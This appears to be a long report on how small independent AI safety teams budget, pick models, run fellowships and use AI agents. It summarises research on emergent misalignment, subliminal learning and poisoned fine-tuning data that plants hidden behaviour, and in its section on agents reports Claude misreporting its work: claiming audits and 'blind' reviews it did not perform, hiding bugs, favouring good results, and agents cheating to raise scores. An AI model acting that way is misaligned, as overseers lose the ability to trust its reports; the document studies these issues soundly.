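Many researchers have worked at a lab or may want to. Transformer notes that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and estimates that OpenAI's median technical salary is about five times the average stipend for a computer science PhD student. Someone who hopes for such a job has a reason not to embarrass the company, but also a reason to do work its staff will notice, and criticism can get their attention. Transformer, whose main funder also pays for much of the independent research, found that people generally handle these conflicts in good faith.

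The emergent misalignment team published an alarming result about an OpenAI model even though OpenAI had given it computing credits. This is evidence against the worst suspicions about company support, but one case can't show how often other teams avoid such topics.

These ties can also save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. A question that would take an outsider a week can take a friend at a lab five minutes to answer. But people who know each other well may overlook the same things.

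### Which steps independence shortens

Suppose a project needs 12 weeks of research and writing. Launches take up a fifth of the lab team's time, as in the earlier example, and ordinary company review takes two weeks. An independent team without funding waits 13 weeks for a private grant, as in the previous section's budget.

| Team | Weeks from idea to publication |
|---|---|
| Lab team whose tools halve the work, ordinary review | 9.5 |
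| Independent team with money in the bank | 12 |
| Lab team, ordinary review | 17 |
| Independent team that has to apply for money | 25 |
| Lab team with a six-month embargo instead | 41 |

The review and launch times are guesses, but the order depends mostly on the largest delays. Independence shortens the time from result to publication, but it saves a lot of time only when the company would have held the paper back. It also lets the lead change the research question without waiting for the company's priorities to change. But an independent team takes longer to raise money and to run experiments that need software the company has already built. If the question concerns an unreleased model, the team may be unable to start.

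Outsiders also usually take longer to get a company to use their results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could try their method on a model Anthropic was about to release. An outside team has to publish, hope the right people read the paper, and wait for them to rebuild the method on their own systems. A founder who wants to benefit from independence should therefore look for questions that can be studied using released models and that a company would be reluctant to ask about its own products.

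## Choosing a model to experiment on

An independent team can only study models that others have released, so it has to choose one based on how much control its research question requires. It can query a closed model (one whose weights the company keeps private) through an API, pay a service to fine-tune a model, or run an open-weight model itself.

Suppose a team suspects that language models agree with their users too readily. They can measure how often this happens by prompting a model. They can also fine-tune a model to flatter people and see what else changes, or run the model themselves and examine what happens inside it when it flatters someone.

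### Prompting a closed model

The team writes 500 factual questions in two versions, one neutral and one in which the user first states a wrong opinion. A short program sends all 1,000 prompts to the model and counts how often the opinion changes the answer. One person can probably set this up in an afternoon. The team controls the prompts and a few settings, and sees only the text the model returns.

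Providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. If each prompt takes 100 tokens and each answer, including the model's reasoning, takes 1,000, the test costs $51 with GPT-6 Astra and $1.22 with the much weaker GPT-5.6 Luna, at the rates in OpenAI's *Pricing*. The slower "batch" service halves both prices. Tests in which a model works on its own for hours cost far more because they use far more tokens.

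Other people can repeat the test only while the company still offers the model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but may give only two weeks for a preview, according to its *Deprecations* page. The first version of GPT-5, from August 2025, shuts down after 16 months, on 11 December 2026. The emergent misalignment paper appeared in Nature nearly 11 months after it was posted online, so a slow journal can take up most of the time a model is available. Once the model is shut down, readers can check only the saved answers.

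A provider's ban on harmful uses can hinder a team testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack. OpenAI's terms have also long barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. A study of whether models flatter users is unlikely to conflict with either rule.

### Fine-tuning through a service

The team trains a model on 6,000 flattering replies and tests whether its behaviour also changes in ways unrelated to flattery. Preparing and checking the replies may take a few days, but starting another training run with new data takes minutes.

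Until recently OpenAI was an obvious choice for this, and Betley's team used its service partly because it was so convenient. In 2026 OpenAI began to close it in steps:

- Since 7 May, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there can't start.
- Since 2 July, organisations also need to have used one of their fine-tuned models in the previous 60 days.
- From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start a new job through the self-serve platform, the one that customers use without negotiating a contract.

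Customers can keep using the models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI has scheduled the retirement of GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, for 23 October 2026. A team founded today can't repeat the original emergent misalignment experiment on GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the researchers who discovered the effect won't be able to after 6 January.

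Teams that switch from OpenAI's fine-tuning service to open-weight models can fine-tune a stronger model than before. The strongest model that OpenAI offered for ordinary fine-tuning on examples was GPT-4.1, from April 2025. It scores 138 on the general capability index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, while the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores 152. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart. However, teams that switch can't compare new results directly with earlier ones, and they lose the chance to alter a model that a frontier lab sells.

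### How Tinker works

The main replacement covered here is Tinker, a fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines, the company that former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded. It offers only open-weight models. The user writes a program on an ordinary computer, and the program calls a few operations that run on the company's machines:

- A training call runs examples through the model, compares its predictions with the real text, and works out how to change the parameters so that the real text becomes more likely.
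- An update call makes those changes.
- A sampling call sends the model a prompt and returns its answer.
- A save call stores the current state of the model.

The program repeats the first two calls until it has worked through the data. The team controls this loop, so it can stop every hundred examples and ask the model questions, which would show when flattery starts to spread to other behaviour. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that Tinker had added a tool for asking such questions during training. It had reported in October that the service also chooses the hardware and recovers from errors automatically. The team therefore doesn't need an engineer for either task.

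Tinker keeps costs down with a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves a table *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, which are the only part that training adjusts:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is a *d* × *k* matrix, *B* is *d* × *r*, and *A* is *r* × *k*, LoRA trains *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *dk*. With *d* = *k* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, that is about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. Some kinds of learning may need more trainable numbers, so a team that finds no effect with LoRA might still find one with full fine-tuning.

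Tinker's models range from four billion parameters to the 2.8 trillion of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some are "base" models, which haven't had the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A team can use these to study whether a habit like flattery comes from that training.

Thinking Machines also makes its own models and released the first, Inkling, in July 2026, with 975 billion parameters. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that the company presents it as a model that customers can adapt, not as the strongest available. Willison thought it looked competitive with Chinese open-weight models. Inkling's final training used data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models, so a team that finds the same behavior in Inkling and Kimi should be careful about counting this as two independent results.

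Tinker also retires models. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists 19 that it withdrew on one day in June 2026, including all its versions of Llama, a Meta model family widely used by researchers. Unlike with OpenAI, anyone who has the original weights can repeat the training elsewhere.

### Running an open-weight model

To look inside a model, the team downloads the weights and rents a machine with suitable GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI. It runs the same 1,000 prompts and records the model's activations as well as its answers. If one pattern of activations appears mainly when the model gives in to the user, the team can suppress that pattern and see whether the model stops giving in. This tests whether the pattern causes the behavior, which is hard to do with prompting or a fine-tuning service.

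The first experiment may take several days to set up, especially for someone who has never used a GPU. Later ones are much quicker if they use the same model.

A model's size is the main obstacle to experimenting on it. Storing the weights takes memory equal to the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Qwen3-8B, a small model, has eight billion parameters and needs about 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, so it fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter. That requires at least 18 of the same GPUs, plus memory for the text the model is processing.

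Kimi K3.1 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, but the team still has to keep all of them in memory. Thinking Machines prices these models by the parameters they use per token and can share the machines among many customers, so large models are relatively cheap there.

For small models, the team could save money by renting GPUs directly. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as the raw compute. Huynh writes for Beam, which sells cloud computing, so the estimate may be high.

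The main strength of open-weight models is that experiments on them can be repeated, but a team can count on this only if it keeps its own copy of the weights. A host that rents out access to a model can stop offering it. Doubleword's *Inkling* page shows that the company shut down its copy on 30 October 2026, three and a half months after the model came out.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. If an open-weight model already flatters its users, a team usually can't look up which training data caused it.

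Inkling also has few restrictions. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets people use, change and share it. NVIDIA also links to an acceptable use policy from Thinking Machines, but Thinking Machines has little means of enforcing such a policy on someone else's computer. A safety team therefore doesn't have to deal with a moderation system, but if it publishes a model it has deliberately made harmful, it can't take the model back.

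### How far open-weight models trail

A team that wants to alter a model or look inside it usually has to use a weaker model than the best closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on a combined set of tests, then counts the days since that closed model's release.

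On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out. Frontier labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the gap between outsiders and the labs' own researchers could be longer.

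Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index since January 2026. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber tests in October, with earlier closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, trailed by about four months on narrow cyber tasks and seven on longer ones that require many steps.

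How much the lag in open-weight models matters depends on the research question. Emergent misalignment appeared in a model from 2024, and today's open-weight models are far more capable. A lag of three or four months is usually acceptable for research on how training changes behaviour or how a model represents a concept. A team without money might wait about that long (13 weeks) for a private grant.

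The gap matters more for behaviour that depends on the newest abilities, such as noticing a test, hiding sabotage in a day's worth of programming, or solving hard problems without writing down the reasoning. An open-weight model may fail to deceive its supervisors simply because it isn't capable enough yet. Results on the Institute's longer cyber tasks suggest that the gap will most affect studies of agents working alone for hours. A team can prompt the newest closed model for these studies, but it can't check its conclusions by altering the model.

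Open-weight models are also poor substitutes for closed ones in research on safeguards, and here waiting a few months may not help. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks on cyberattacks or potentially dangerous biology, so a team could not use it to study how well refusals hold up on those topics.

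### The price of one run

Fine-tuning on 6,000 short examples is still cheap. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- Each example has 400 tokens, and training goes through the data once, for a total of 2.4 million tokens.
- The team then asks eight questions 100 times each, with 50 tokens per question and 250 per answer. Kimi K3.1 Pro always reasons before it answers, so it gets 1,000 tokens per answer.
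- GPT-4o grades every answer twice, once for harm and once for coherence, reading 500 tokens and writing five each time. This costs $2.08 whichever model the team trains.

| Model | Price list | Training, per million tokens | Training | Testing and grading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | $25.00 | $60.00 | $5.23 | $65 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | $5.00 | $12.00 | $2.75 | $15 |
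| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Tinker | $32.00 | $76.80 | $22.32 | $99 |
| Inkling | Tinker | $5.61 | $13.46 | $3.09 | $17 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Tinker | $1.50 | $3.60 | $2.29 | $6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Tinker | $0.44 | $1.06 | $2.21 | $3 |

Models divide text into tokens differently, so actual bills would vary somewhat. OpenAI's prices now apply only to customers it still allows to train models.

If Huynh is right, running Qwen3-8B on rented GPUs would save between 53 and 79 cents per training run. A researcher who costs $8,000 a month costs about $380 per working day, so it would take roughly 500 to 700 runs to recover the cost of one day spent on setup. For experiments of this size, the reason to run a model yourself is to inspect its internals.

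It makes sense to debug an experiment on a $3 model. But a team that sees no effect there should try a stronger model before dropping the idea, as the emergent misalignment team's results with GPT-4o mini suggest.

A paper needs many training runs. Training on four datasets, five times each to check that the result isn't a fluke, would cost about $1,300 with GPT-4o or $330 with Inkling. Either amount is less than a researcher earns in a week.

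### The price of a whole project

Fellowships budget much more than this. In early 2026 MATS allowed each fellow $1,000 a week for computing, or $12,000 over a 12-week programme. It then raised the allowance to $2,000 a week to encourage more ambitious projects. Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000 a month for computing, almost as much as their stipend of $3,850 a week. Its fellows mainly use open models and public APIs. The earlier MATS allowance would pay for about 180 of the GPT-4o runs above, or more than 700 with Inkling.

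Some of the difference pays for failed ideas and repeated tests. But the biggest bills tend to come from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and is rewarded for its better attempts. A few MATS fellows who used it spent more than $40,000 in three months.

A rough calculation shows how this happens. Suppose each step of training uses 64 tasks, the model makes 16 attempts at each, and an attempt takes 4,000 tokens. That is 4.1 million tokens per step and 819 million over 200 steps, about 340 times as many as in the run on 6,000 examples. The team pays once to generate these tokens and again to train on them. With Inkling that comes to

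819 × ($4.68 + $5.61) ≈ $8,400

so five runs cost about $42,000. With Qwen3-8B, one run costs about $850, and here renting GPUs directly could save several hundred dollars each time.

Prompting a model or fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples is cheap, but other work a small team might want to do is not. At the MATS rate of $2,000 a week each, three people would spend about $26,000 a month on computing. That is as much as all three salaries in the earlier grant example, where the lead cost $10,000 a month and the other two cost $8,000 each. That example allowed only $4,000 a month for models and computing, so using the MATS rate would raise its six-month total from $210,000 to about $357,000.

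But these allowances are weak evidence of how much money good research needs. People with a generous budget have little reason to economise, and at least one MATS fellow who asked for extra money thought afterwards that the project could have spent much less. The same fellow had expected to be able to pay for this kind of research from an ordinary salary, but gave up that idea.

Prices can also rise. Tinker raised the price of training Qwen3-8B by 10% in July 2026. A team writing a six-month budget should probably leave room for increases and for moving to another model if the provider retires the first one.

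### What cheap access can explain

A team of three couldn't do most of the experiments described here without APIs and downloadable weights. This access also lets the team start sooner, since it doesn't have to buy machines or wait for time on a company's. It largely explains why small teams can compete with frontier labs.

Access to models can't explain why a few small teams stand out, because nearly everyone has the same access. In autumn 2024, any of the field's other small organisations, or any student with a credit card, could have trained GPT-4o on insecure code. At the current price, the training would have cost about $60. A funder who pays for models gives a team something it needs, but no advantage over the others.

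Free credits and larger budgets let some teams try more ideas. Access to models also differs. Organisations that kept using their fine-tuned OpenAI models can train new ones until 6 January 2027, while one founded in June 2026 can't. That could explain why one team gets a result that another can't, but the advantage comes from having started earlier, which a large organisation could have done just as easily.

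## Planning the work as short, fixed-length projects

Nearly anyone can use a model, so a team's speed depends more on how it uses its time. Many small teams work in sprints, which are research projects with a fixed end date. Fellowships offer the most evidence on how well this works, because they help people who may never have done safety research produce a paper within months.

### Four designs

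MATS is the largest of the fellowships covered here. Anthropic has run its own since March 2025, and LASR Labs puts newcomers into research teams in London. Neel Nanda, who mentors for MATS, uses a two-week sprint to decide whom to supervise.

| | Selection | Supervision | Support | Length | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | About 120 offers for 2,200 applicants | One or more mentors | Research manager, housing, meals | 12 weeks, optional extension | Independent research, often a paper later |
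| Anthropic Fellows | References, technical tests, interviews | Anthropic researchers | Shared office, research expenses | Four months, possible extension | Something public, usually a paper |
| LASR Labs | Skills test and interview | One supervisor per team of 3–4 | Project management, workshops, food, office | 13 weeks | One submitted paper per team |
| Nanda's sprint | A 12-hour research task | Little, since pairs direct themselves | Online talks and sessions, stipend | Two weeks | A small project that decides admission |

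MATS now runs three cohorts a year, and its main programme is getting shorter. The cohort that ended in December 2026 lasted only ten weeks. Fellows who do well can apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months, and MATS has recently accepted about 80% of those who applied. Each fellow gets a research manager, whom one fellow compared to a life coach with some research expertise. In summer 2026, MATS had a language model screen out the weakest applicants and grade the rest on research, technical and soft skills. About 600 could then apply to particular mentors, who ranked them.

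At Anthropic, mentors pitch projects and fellows choose among them, so fellows don't have to find their own question. The pilot cohort had six months, and Anthropic wanted each fellow to finish with a paper as first or joint first author.

In 2024, LASR Labs participants worked in teams of four for 12 weeks. The programme now lasts 13 weeks, with the first week set aside for choosing projects. Participants study a handful of proposals and say which they prefer, then staff sort them into teams.

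Nanda's process is the most demanding. For the round that began in autumn 2025, applicants spent about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and sent in what they had learned. About 32 of them then spent five weeks in an online phase that ended with a full-time sprint in pairs. The sprint largely decided which eight or so would get the 12-week research phase, in which each pair writes a paper and meets Nanda for an hour and a half a week. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues write in MATS's review of its winter 2023–24 programme that ten of 30 people got through in an earlier round. In a later round, Nanda helped eight to ten of the people who didn't get through turn their sprint projects into papers.

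### Starting with the step most likely to fail

A fixed end date leaves a team little time to change course if it finds out late that a project won't work. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, used to do the easy parts of a project first. When he reached the hard part, he would hit an obstacle that ruined the plan and have to throw the easy work away. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, he recommends starting with the steps that reveal the most per hour about whether the project will fail.

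Suppose a project has two steps and both must succeed. Step A takes 10 days and succeeds 90% of the time, while step B takes 3 days and succeeds 30% of the time. The team can do them in either order and stops if one fails. The average cost in days is

A first: 10 + 0.9 × 3 = 12.7

B first: 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 6

The project has a 27% chance of success whichever comes first, so the order affects only how long the team takes to find out whether it succeeds. A team that tries such projects one after another until one succeeds needs 6/0.27 ≈ 22 working days on average if it starts each one with B and 47 if it starts each one with A, out of the 60 in a 12-week fellowship.

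In general, if a step takes *t* days and succeeds with probability *p*, the team should start with the step that has the highest

(1 − *p*) / *t*

which is the chance of failure per day of work. Step B scores 23% and step A only 1%. Steinhardt writes that comparing average costs becomes unmanageable with many steps, because *K* steps have *K*! possible orders. In fact, sorting by this ratio always gives the lowest average cost if the steps succeed or fail independently, since swapping two neighbouring steps doesn't change what the others cost.

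This rule assumes that a team discovers a failure only at the end of a step. For steps that can fail at any moment, Steinhardt sorts by ln(1/*p*)/*t* instead. The two rules can disagree. In one of his examples, a 30-minute task succeeds 90% of the time and a four-hour task succeeds 40% of the time. The first rule puts the short task first, and the second puts the long one first. But under the first rule's assumption, the expected time is 246 minutes starting with the short task and 252 starting with the long one, so a team shouldn't spend long on a decision this close.

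Steinhardt expects a larger gain from "de-risking", which means quickly checking for signs that a step will fail before doing it properly. For example, a team that needs a huge dataset could first download a few thousand examples and read some of them. In the two-step example, if a half-day trial caught four fifths of B's failures, the average time would fall from 6 days to 4.8.

Steinhardt admits that the probabilities are the weak point, and he sorts steps only into rough classes of likelihood. He guesses that ordering tasks this way makes research two to three times as efficient, but his evidence is his own career. After making little progress for over a year, he began finishing a project every four months on average, but he had also changed other habits. He also warns that a failed experiment usually rules out only one version of an idea. OpenAI's system rejected Betley's first insecure-code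 file, and a team that treated the rejection as a failed step would have dropped the work on emergent misalignment.

A MATS team in early 2026 spent about five of its 12 weeks on small trial experiments before choosing a project, while most teams there spend two weeks at most. The long search makes sense if projects differ a lot in value and short trials can show which are better, but a team that starts its main experiment in week six has little time to recover from a mistake.

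### Subliminal learning

One of the best-known papers from the Anthropic programme is about subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. In the main experiment, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls writes lists of numbers. Another copy of the same model, the "student", trains on those lists and then tends to name the owl as its favourite animal.

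The same thing happened with worse traits. The team used misaligned teachers and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the students were still more likely to give dangerous answers, Scientific American reported. This is worrying because developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and reading the text wouldn't reveal the problem. The effect appeared only when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

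The paper came out in July 2025. Anthropic had planned to start its first cohort of fellows in mid-March, so the project probably took about four months, two months less than the programme allowed. The paper's first authors, Alex Cloud and Minh Le, were fellows, and Anthropic lists Samuel Marks and Owain Evans among their mentors. The other authors were James Chua, Jacob Hilton, Jan Betley and Anna Sztyber-Betley.

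Three of the eight authors had also worked on emergent misalignment, so the fellows joined people who had just spent months studying how odd training data affects a model. They also didn't need special access. Although Anthropic funded the work, they got reliable results by fine-tuning GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's public service.

The effect may be narrower than it first seemed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect in open-weight models to LoRA, the method Tinker uses to keep fine-tuning cheap. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA also explains the original GPT results. The objection came 11 months after the original paper, long after a four-month fellowship would have ended.

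In this case, though, the fellowship led to further work. Le moved from independent research to the fellowship and then to a job at Anthropic, according to the podcast episode *Inside the Viral Subliminal Learning AI Paper with author Minh Le*. Cloud also joined Anthropic and co-authored a later fellowship paper with Truthful AI. That paper, *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), shows that harmful training examples with little effect on their own can plant a hidden behaviour when mixed with harmless ones. Its experiments include subliminal learning among other settings.

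### Long days and free dinners

A fellow who attended MATS from January to March 2026 estimates that most fellows worked 10 to 12 hours every weekday, and probably another two to eight hours over the weekend. That is 52 to 68 hours a week, or 624 to 816 hours in 12 weeks. Anthropic asks its fellows for 40 hours a week, or about 690 hours in four months. If Anthropic's fellows keep to that, fellows in the two programmes do roughly the same amount of work, and MATS fellows finish in fewer weeks by working longer hours.

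MATS makes those days possible by taking care of nearly everything else. It houses the fellows and gives them $25 each for a delivered lunch and dinner. Its staff deal with broken printers, leaks and requests for a better monitor. The fellow would have cooked to save money if MATS had offered the choice, but thinks the delivered meals made everyone more productive.

Research managers seem to help more modestly. In the survey by Rocket and colleagues, the median fellow and the median mentor each reported getting 10% more done because of research management. The fellows also put the gain at ten productive hours, though 10% of a ten-week programme would be about 40. They valued the service at $1,000, and mentors valued it at $3,000. These numbers are all imprecise, because people are bad at estimating what they would have done without help.

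Suppose that fellows work 60 hours a week instead of 40 and that research management adds 10%. Twelve weeks then contain

12 × 1.5 × 1.1 ≈ 20

weeks of ordinary work. A team with normal hours and no support would take about five months to do what these fellows do in under three. The true difference is probably smaller, because the last hours of a 12-hour day are unlikely to be as good as the first.

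Other advantages don't depend on long hours. The fellow avoided two dead ends after learning over dinner that others were already working on the same ideas. Every Thursday the team presented its experiments to its mentors, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud, and planned the next week with them. The fellow sometimes discovered that a full day's work could never have succeeded, which was painful but wasted much less time than finding out a month later. A founder could copy these reviews for almost nothing, and a desk in a shared office would lead to some of the same casual conversations.

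The fellow found the pace surprisingly sustainable for 12 weeks. One reader doubted that anyone could keep it up for years, and worried that people working this hard would stop asking whether their project was worth doing. A funder who sees a fellowship's output shouldn't expect the same speed from those people once they have to handle their own meals and fundraising.

### What the programmes produce

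When Anthropic was recruiting for its May and July 2026 fellowship cohorts, it reported that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time job offer. More than 200 people have now taken part, and Anthropic's newer figures are lower. Over 65% have published work from their fellowship, and over 35% of past fellows have joined the company. The figures may be lower because recent fellows have had less time to publish and not everyone who gets an offer accepts it, though quality may also have fallen as the programme grew.

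Nawab (2026) reports that half of the NeurIPS submissions from LASR Labs' spring 2025 cohort were accepted. LASR Labs counts three papers at that year's main conference. If all three came from this cohort, it made only about six submissions.

MATS has larger totals. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, it reported 446 fellows, more than 150 papers and 7,400 citations. A few months later, it reported more than 500 fellows, 200 papers and 12,300 citations. That is about two papers for every five fellows, partly because fellows often write together.

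Those papers usually take longer than the main programme. When MATS surveyed the fellows who stayed for the 2024 extension, most felt that after ten weeks they had only just built up momentum and were far from publishable results. After four more months, about 75% had released something, whether a paper, a forum post or code. MATS also reports that 57% had a peer-reviewed paper, but it is inconsistent about whether that is a share of everyone or only of those who had released something.

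A 2025 survey of MATS alumni shows the same delay. Of the 73 respondents from the fourth to seventh rounds, 77% had published something since the programme, compared with 36% of the 33 from the eighth round, who had finished most recently. Successful alumni are more likely to answer such surveys, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound. So "a paper in 12 weeks" describes LASR's target fairly well, but six months or more would be closer for many MATS fellows.

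### Do short projects produce the wrong research?

A MATS mentor walked around a poster session and found most of the projects shallow. The mentor blamed incentives, since fellows' careers benefit most from results they can show, even when mentors want them to spend their time thinking. Dan Braun, another safety researcher, argues more broadly that jobs and funding favour unambitious work. Ambitious proposals rarely have good short-term milestones, so funders find them hard to judge. Braun doesn't know whether grantmakers could easily fix this, and thinks the same is probably true of any research field.

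MATS accepts part of this description. It has said that its mentors increasingly look for people who can run experiments, and that many think fellows can learn taste on the job. It also tries to choose mentors with different research agendas, so that the programme as a whole takes a variety of risks. That didn't work very well in winter 2023–24, when 52% of fellows' presentations were about interpretability, and MATS planned to reduce that share. Individual mentors can also resist the pressure. The mentor who complained about the posters has since chosen fellows who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking, even if they had nothing to show at the end.

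Steinhardt's rule is another defence, since a team that can rule out a bad idea in three days has time to try more ideas that are unlikely to work. But it only works for ideas that can fail quickly. A 12-week programme will exclude an idea that takes six months to produce its first informative result, however promising it is.

Mentors' time is the main limit on how many fellows a programme can take. In the 2023–24 survey, 95% of mentors said another fellow would slow their own projects. MATS responds by selecting strictly and by giving research managers the parts of supervision that don't need an expert. Nanda can supervise four pairs in six hours a week by meeting each for an hour and a half. However, a pair that misunderstands his advice may lose several days before the next meeting unless he answers a message sooner.

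Work also gets lost when fellows leave. In 2024 some new fellows set out to build on the research of an earlier fellow they didn't know, and MATS admitted that it should have introduced them. Of the 18 people MATS surveyed five months after the 2024 fellowship extension, three had no job, and MATS promised more career coaching. It has also made the extension longer and now funds it, whereas the 2024 fellows had to find their own grants.

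The number of papers is weak evidence of whether the projects were worth doing. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 survey, 68% of alumni had published alignment work, but the most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post. Some of the work would have been done anyway. When MATS asked its 2023–24 fellows what they would otherwise have done that winter, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said independent alignment research with a mentor.

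Anthropic instead cites results that people use. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of attacks, and it became a key part of the company's safeguards. This is better evidence than a paper count, but it is one success chosen from the work of more than 200 fellows. MATS mostly cites careers. About 80% of its older alumni now work in AI safety or security. Its staff say that Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, has investigated the program's impact in detail several times, but none of those investigations is public.

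## Using AI agents to do more of the work

A team with a fixed end date can test more ideas if each one takes less of its time. AI agents are appealing because they can work while the researcher does something else. Researchers who use them tend to report that agents are fast, do best when their work can be scored numerically, and often fail to detect wrong results.

### Choosing a question and building the data

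Agents can search far more papers than a person has time to read, so they are useful for suggesting things to try. They are less reliable at choosing between projects, as the *TASTE* results showed.

Building a dataset takes more care than it seems to. The fellow who described the long days at MATS in early 2026 used Anthropic's Claude for all coding, and complains about its data work in *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*. Claude would approve a dataset meant to show some trait, but when the fellow read the examples, many barely showed the trait or only talked about it. Sometimes Claude had searched for words connected with the trait without reading the replies, then called this a thorough audit. Given a long list of replies to check, it often looked at fewer than 10% of them.

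A mistake like this can ruin a project without anyone noticing. A team could train a model on 6,000 supposedly flattering replies, see no effect because most of them aren't flattering, and drop a good idea. The fellow used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and newer models may do better, but a person can read a hundred examples in just an hour or two.

### Writing code and running experiments

Agents help most with coding. The same fellow found Claude really good at quickly writing code that works, though it also hid bugs.

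Before agents were this good, teams got some of the same speed by sharing code. Hughes and Perez, in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, released two collections of code that Perez's MATS fellows used, so new projects didn't have to start from nothing. They also recommend writing quick, untidy code until an idea looks promising, and only then adding tests and code reviews. Perez does about 75% of his work this way, and tested one kind of jailbreak in about 50 lines. Their post mentions an early coding agent, Devin, which cost $500 a month and got stuck on the wrong version of Python.

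Code that passes its tests can still be poor. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Poor code matters less in a 50-line trial than in software that other researchers will build on.

Agents can also run experiments overnight. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how a researcher left Claude to improve sparse autoencoders, interpretability tools that try to split a model's activations into separate concepts. An artificial test with about 16,000 known concepts measured progress, and each training run took only 20 minutes. By morning, the accuracy score had risen from 0.88 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. It reached 0.97 within another day, with occasional hints from the researcher.

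Claude came up with two of the five changes that helped. One was very minor. The other was its most surprising idea, which came from a 2010 paper the researcher had never heard of. The remaining three changes came from the researcher's suggestions or existing code.

The researcher hasn't been able to show that the changes help on real language models, where the idea from the 2010 paper seems to fail at its original setting. Testing one change properly on these models can cost more than $1,000. One reader warned that agents try so many ideas that some will score well by chance, and the researcher agreed that this had probably happened here.

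In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, another interpretability researcher describes having thought that speeding up safety research tenfold would need dangerously capable AI. The researcher's team spent most of its time training toy models with different settings, studying the results and trying again. Agents could do much of this, so the researcher estimated that better tools alone would make the work three to five times as fast as a year earlier. Two months later, the researcher cut the estimate for the team's current work to 1.5 to 2 times because the team had moved to real models. Runs took over three hours instead of under one, and the results were harder to judge.

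### Checking results and writing up

Claude once said that an idea for improving sparse autoencoders didn't work, but a bug had kept the experiment from testing it. Claude found the mistake only after the researcher told it to check whether the code was running.

The MATS fellow saw a worse failure. To check whether a dataset clearly showed some behaviour, the fellow asked Claude to have other agents compare two datasets "blindly" and guess the difference. But Claude frequently put the behaviour's name in the file name before asking the agents which behaviour the file contained. This made the test worthless, yet Claude reported that it had done a blind review.

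Running more agents makes such mistakes harder to catch. The fellow settled on two Claudes working on separate experiments, sometimes adding one or two more for small jobs such as making graphs. When the fellow tried four full experiments at once, all four had critical logical flaws.

Claude made good graphs, but it selected favourable results and played down problems. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon, that often misled the researchers who read them. Agents told to raise a score also sometimes cheated brazenly. So a team that lets agents write everything up may spend the time it saved on working out what happened, and may also add to the already large number of AI-assisted papers.

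Using more agents as reviewers helps less than it seems to. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. One reason, explained in the forum version, is that agents share weights and training data, so their mistakes are correlated. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. Together they miss only 0.8% if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% if they all miss the same flaws.

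### How much faster are people with AI?

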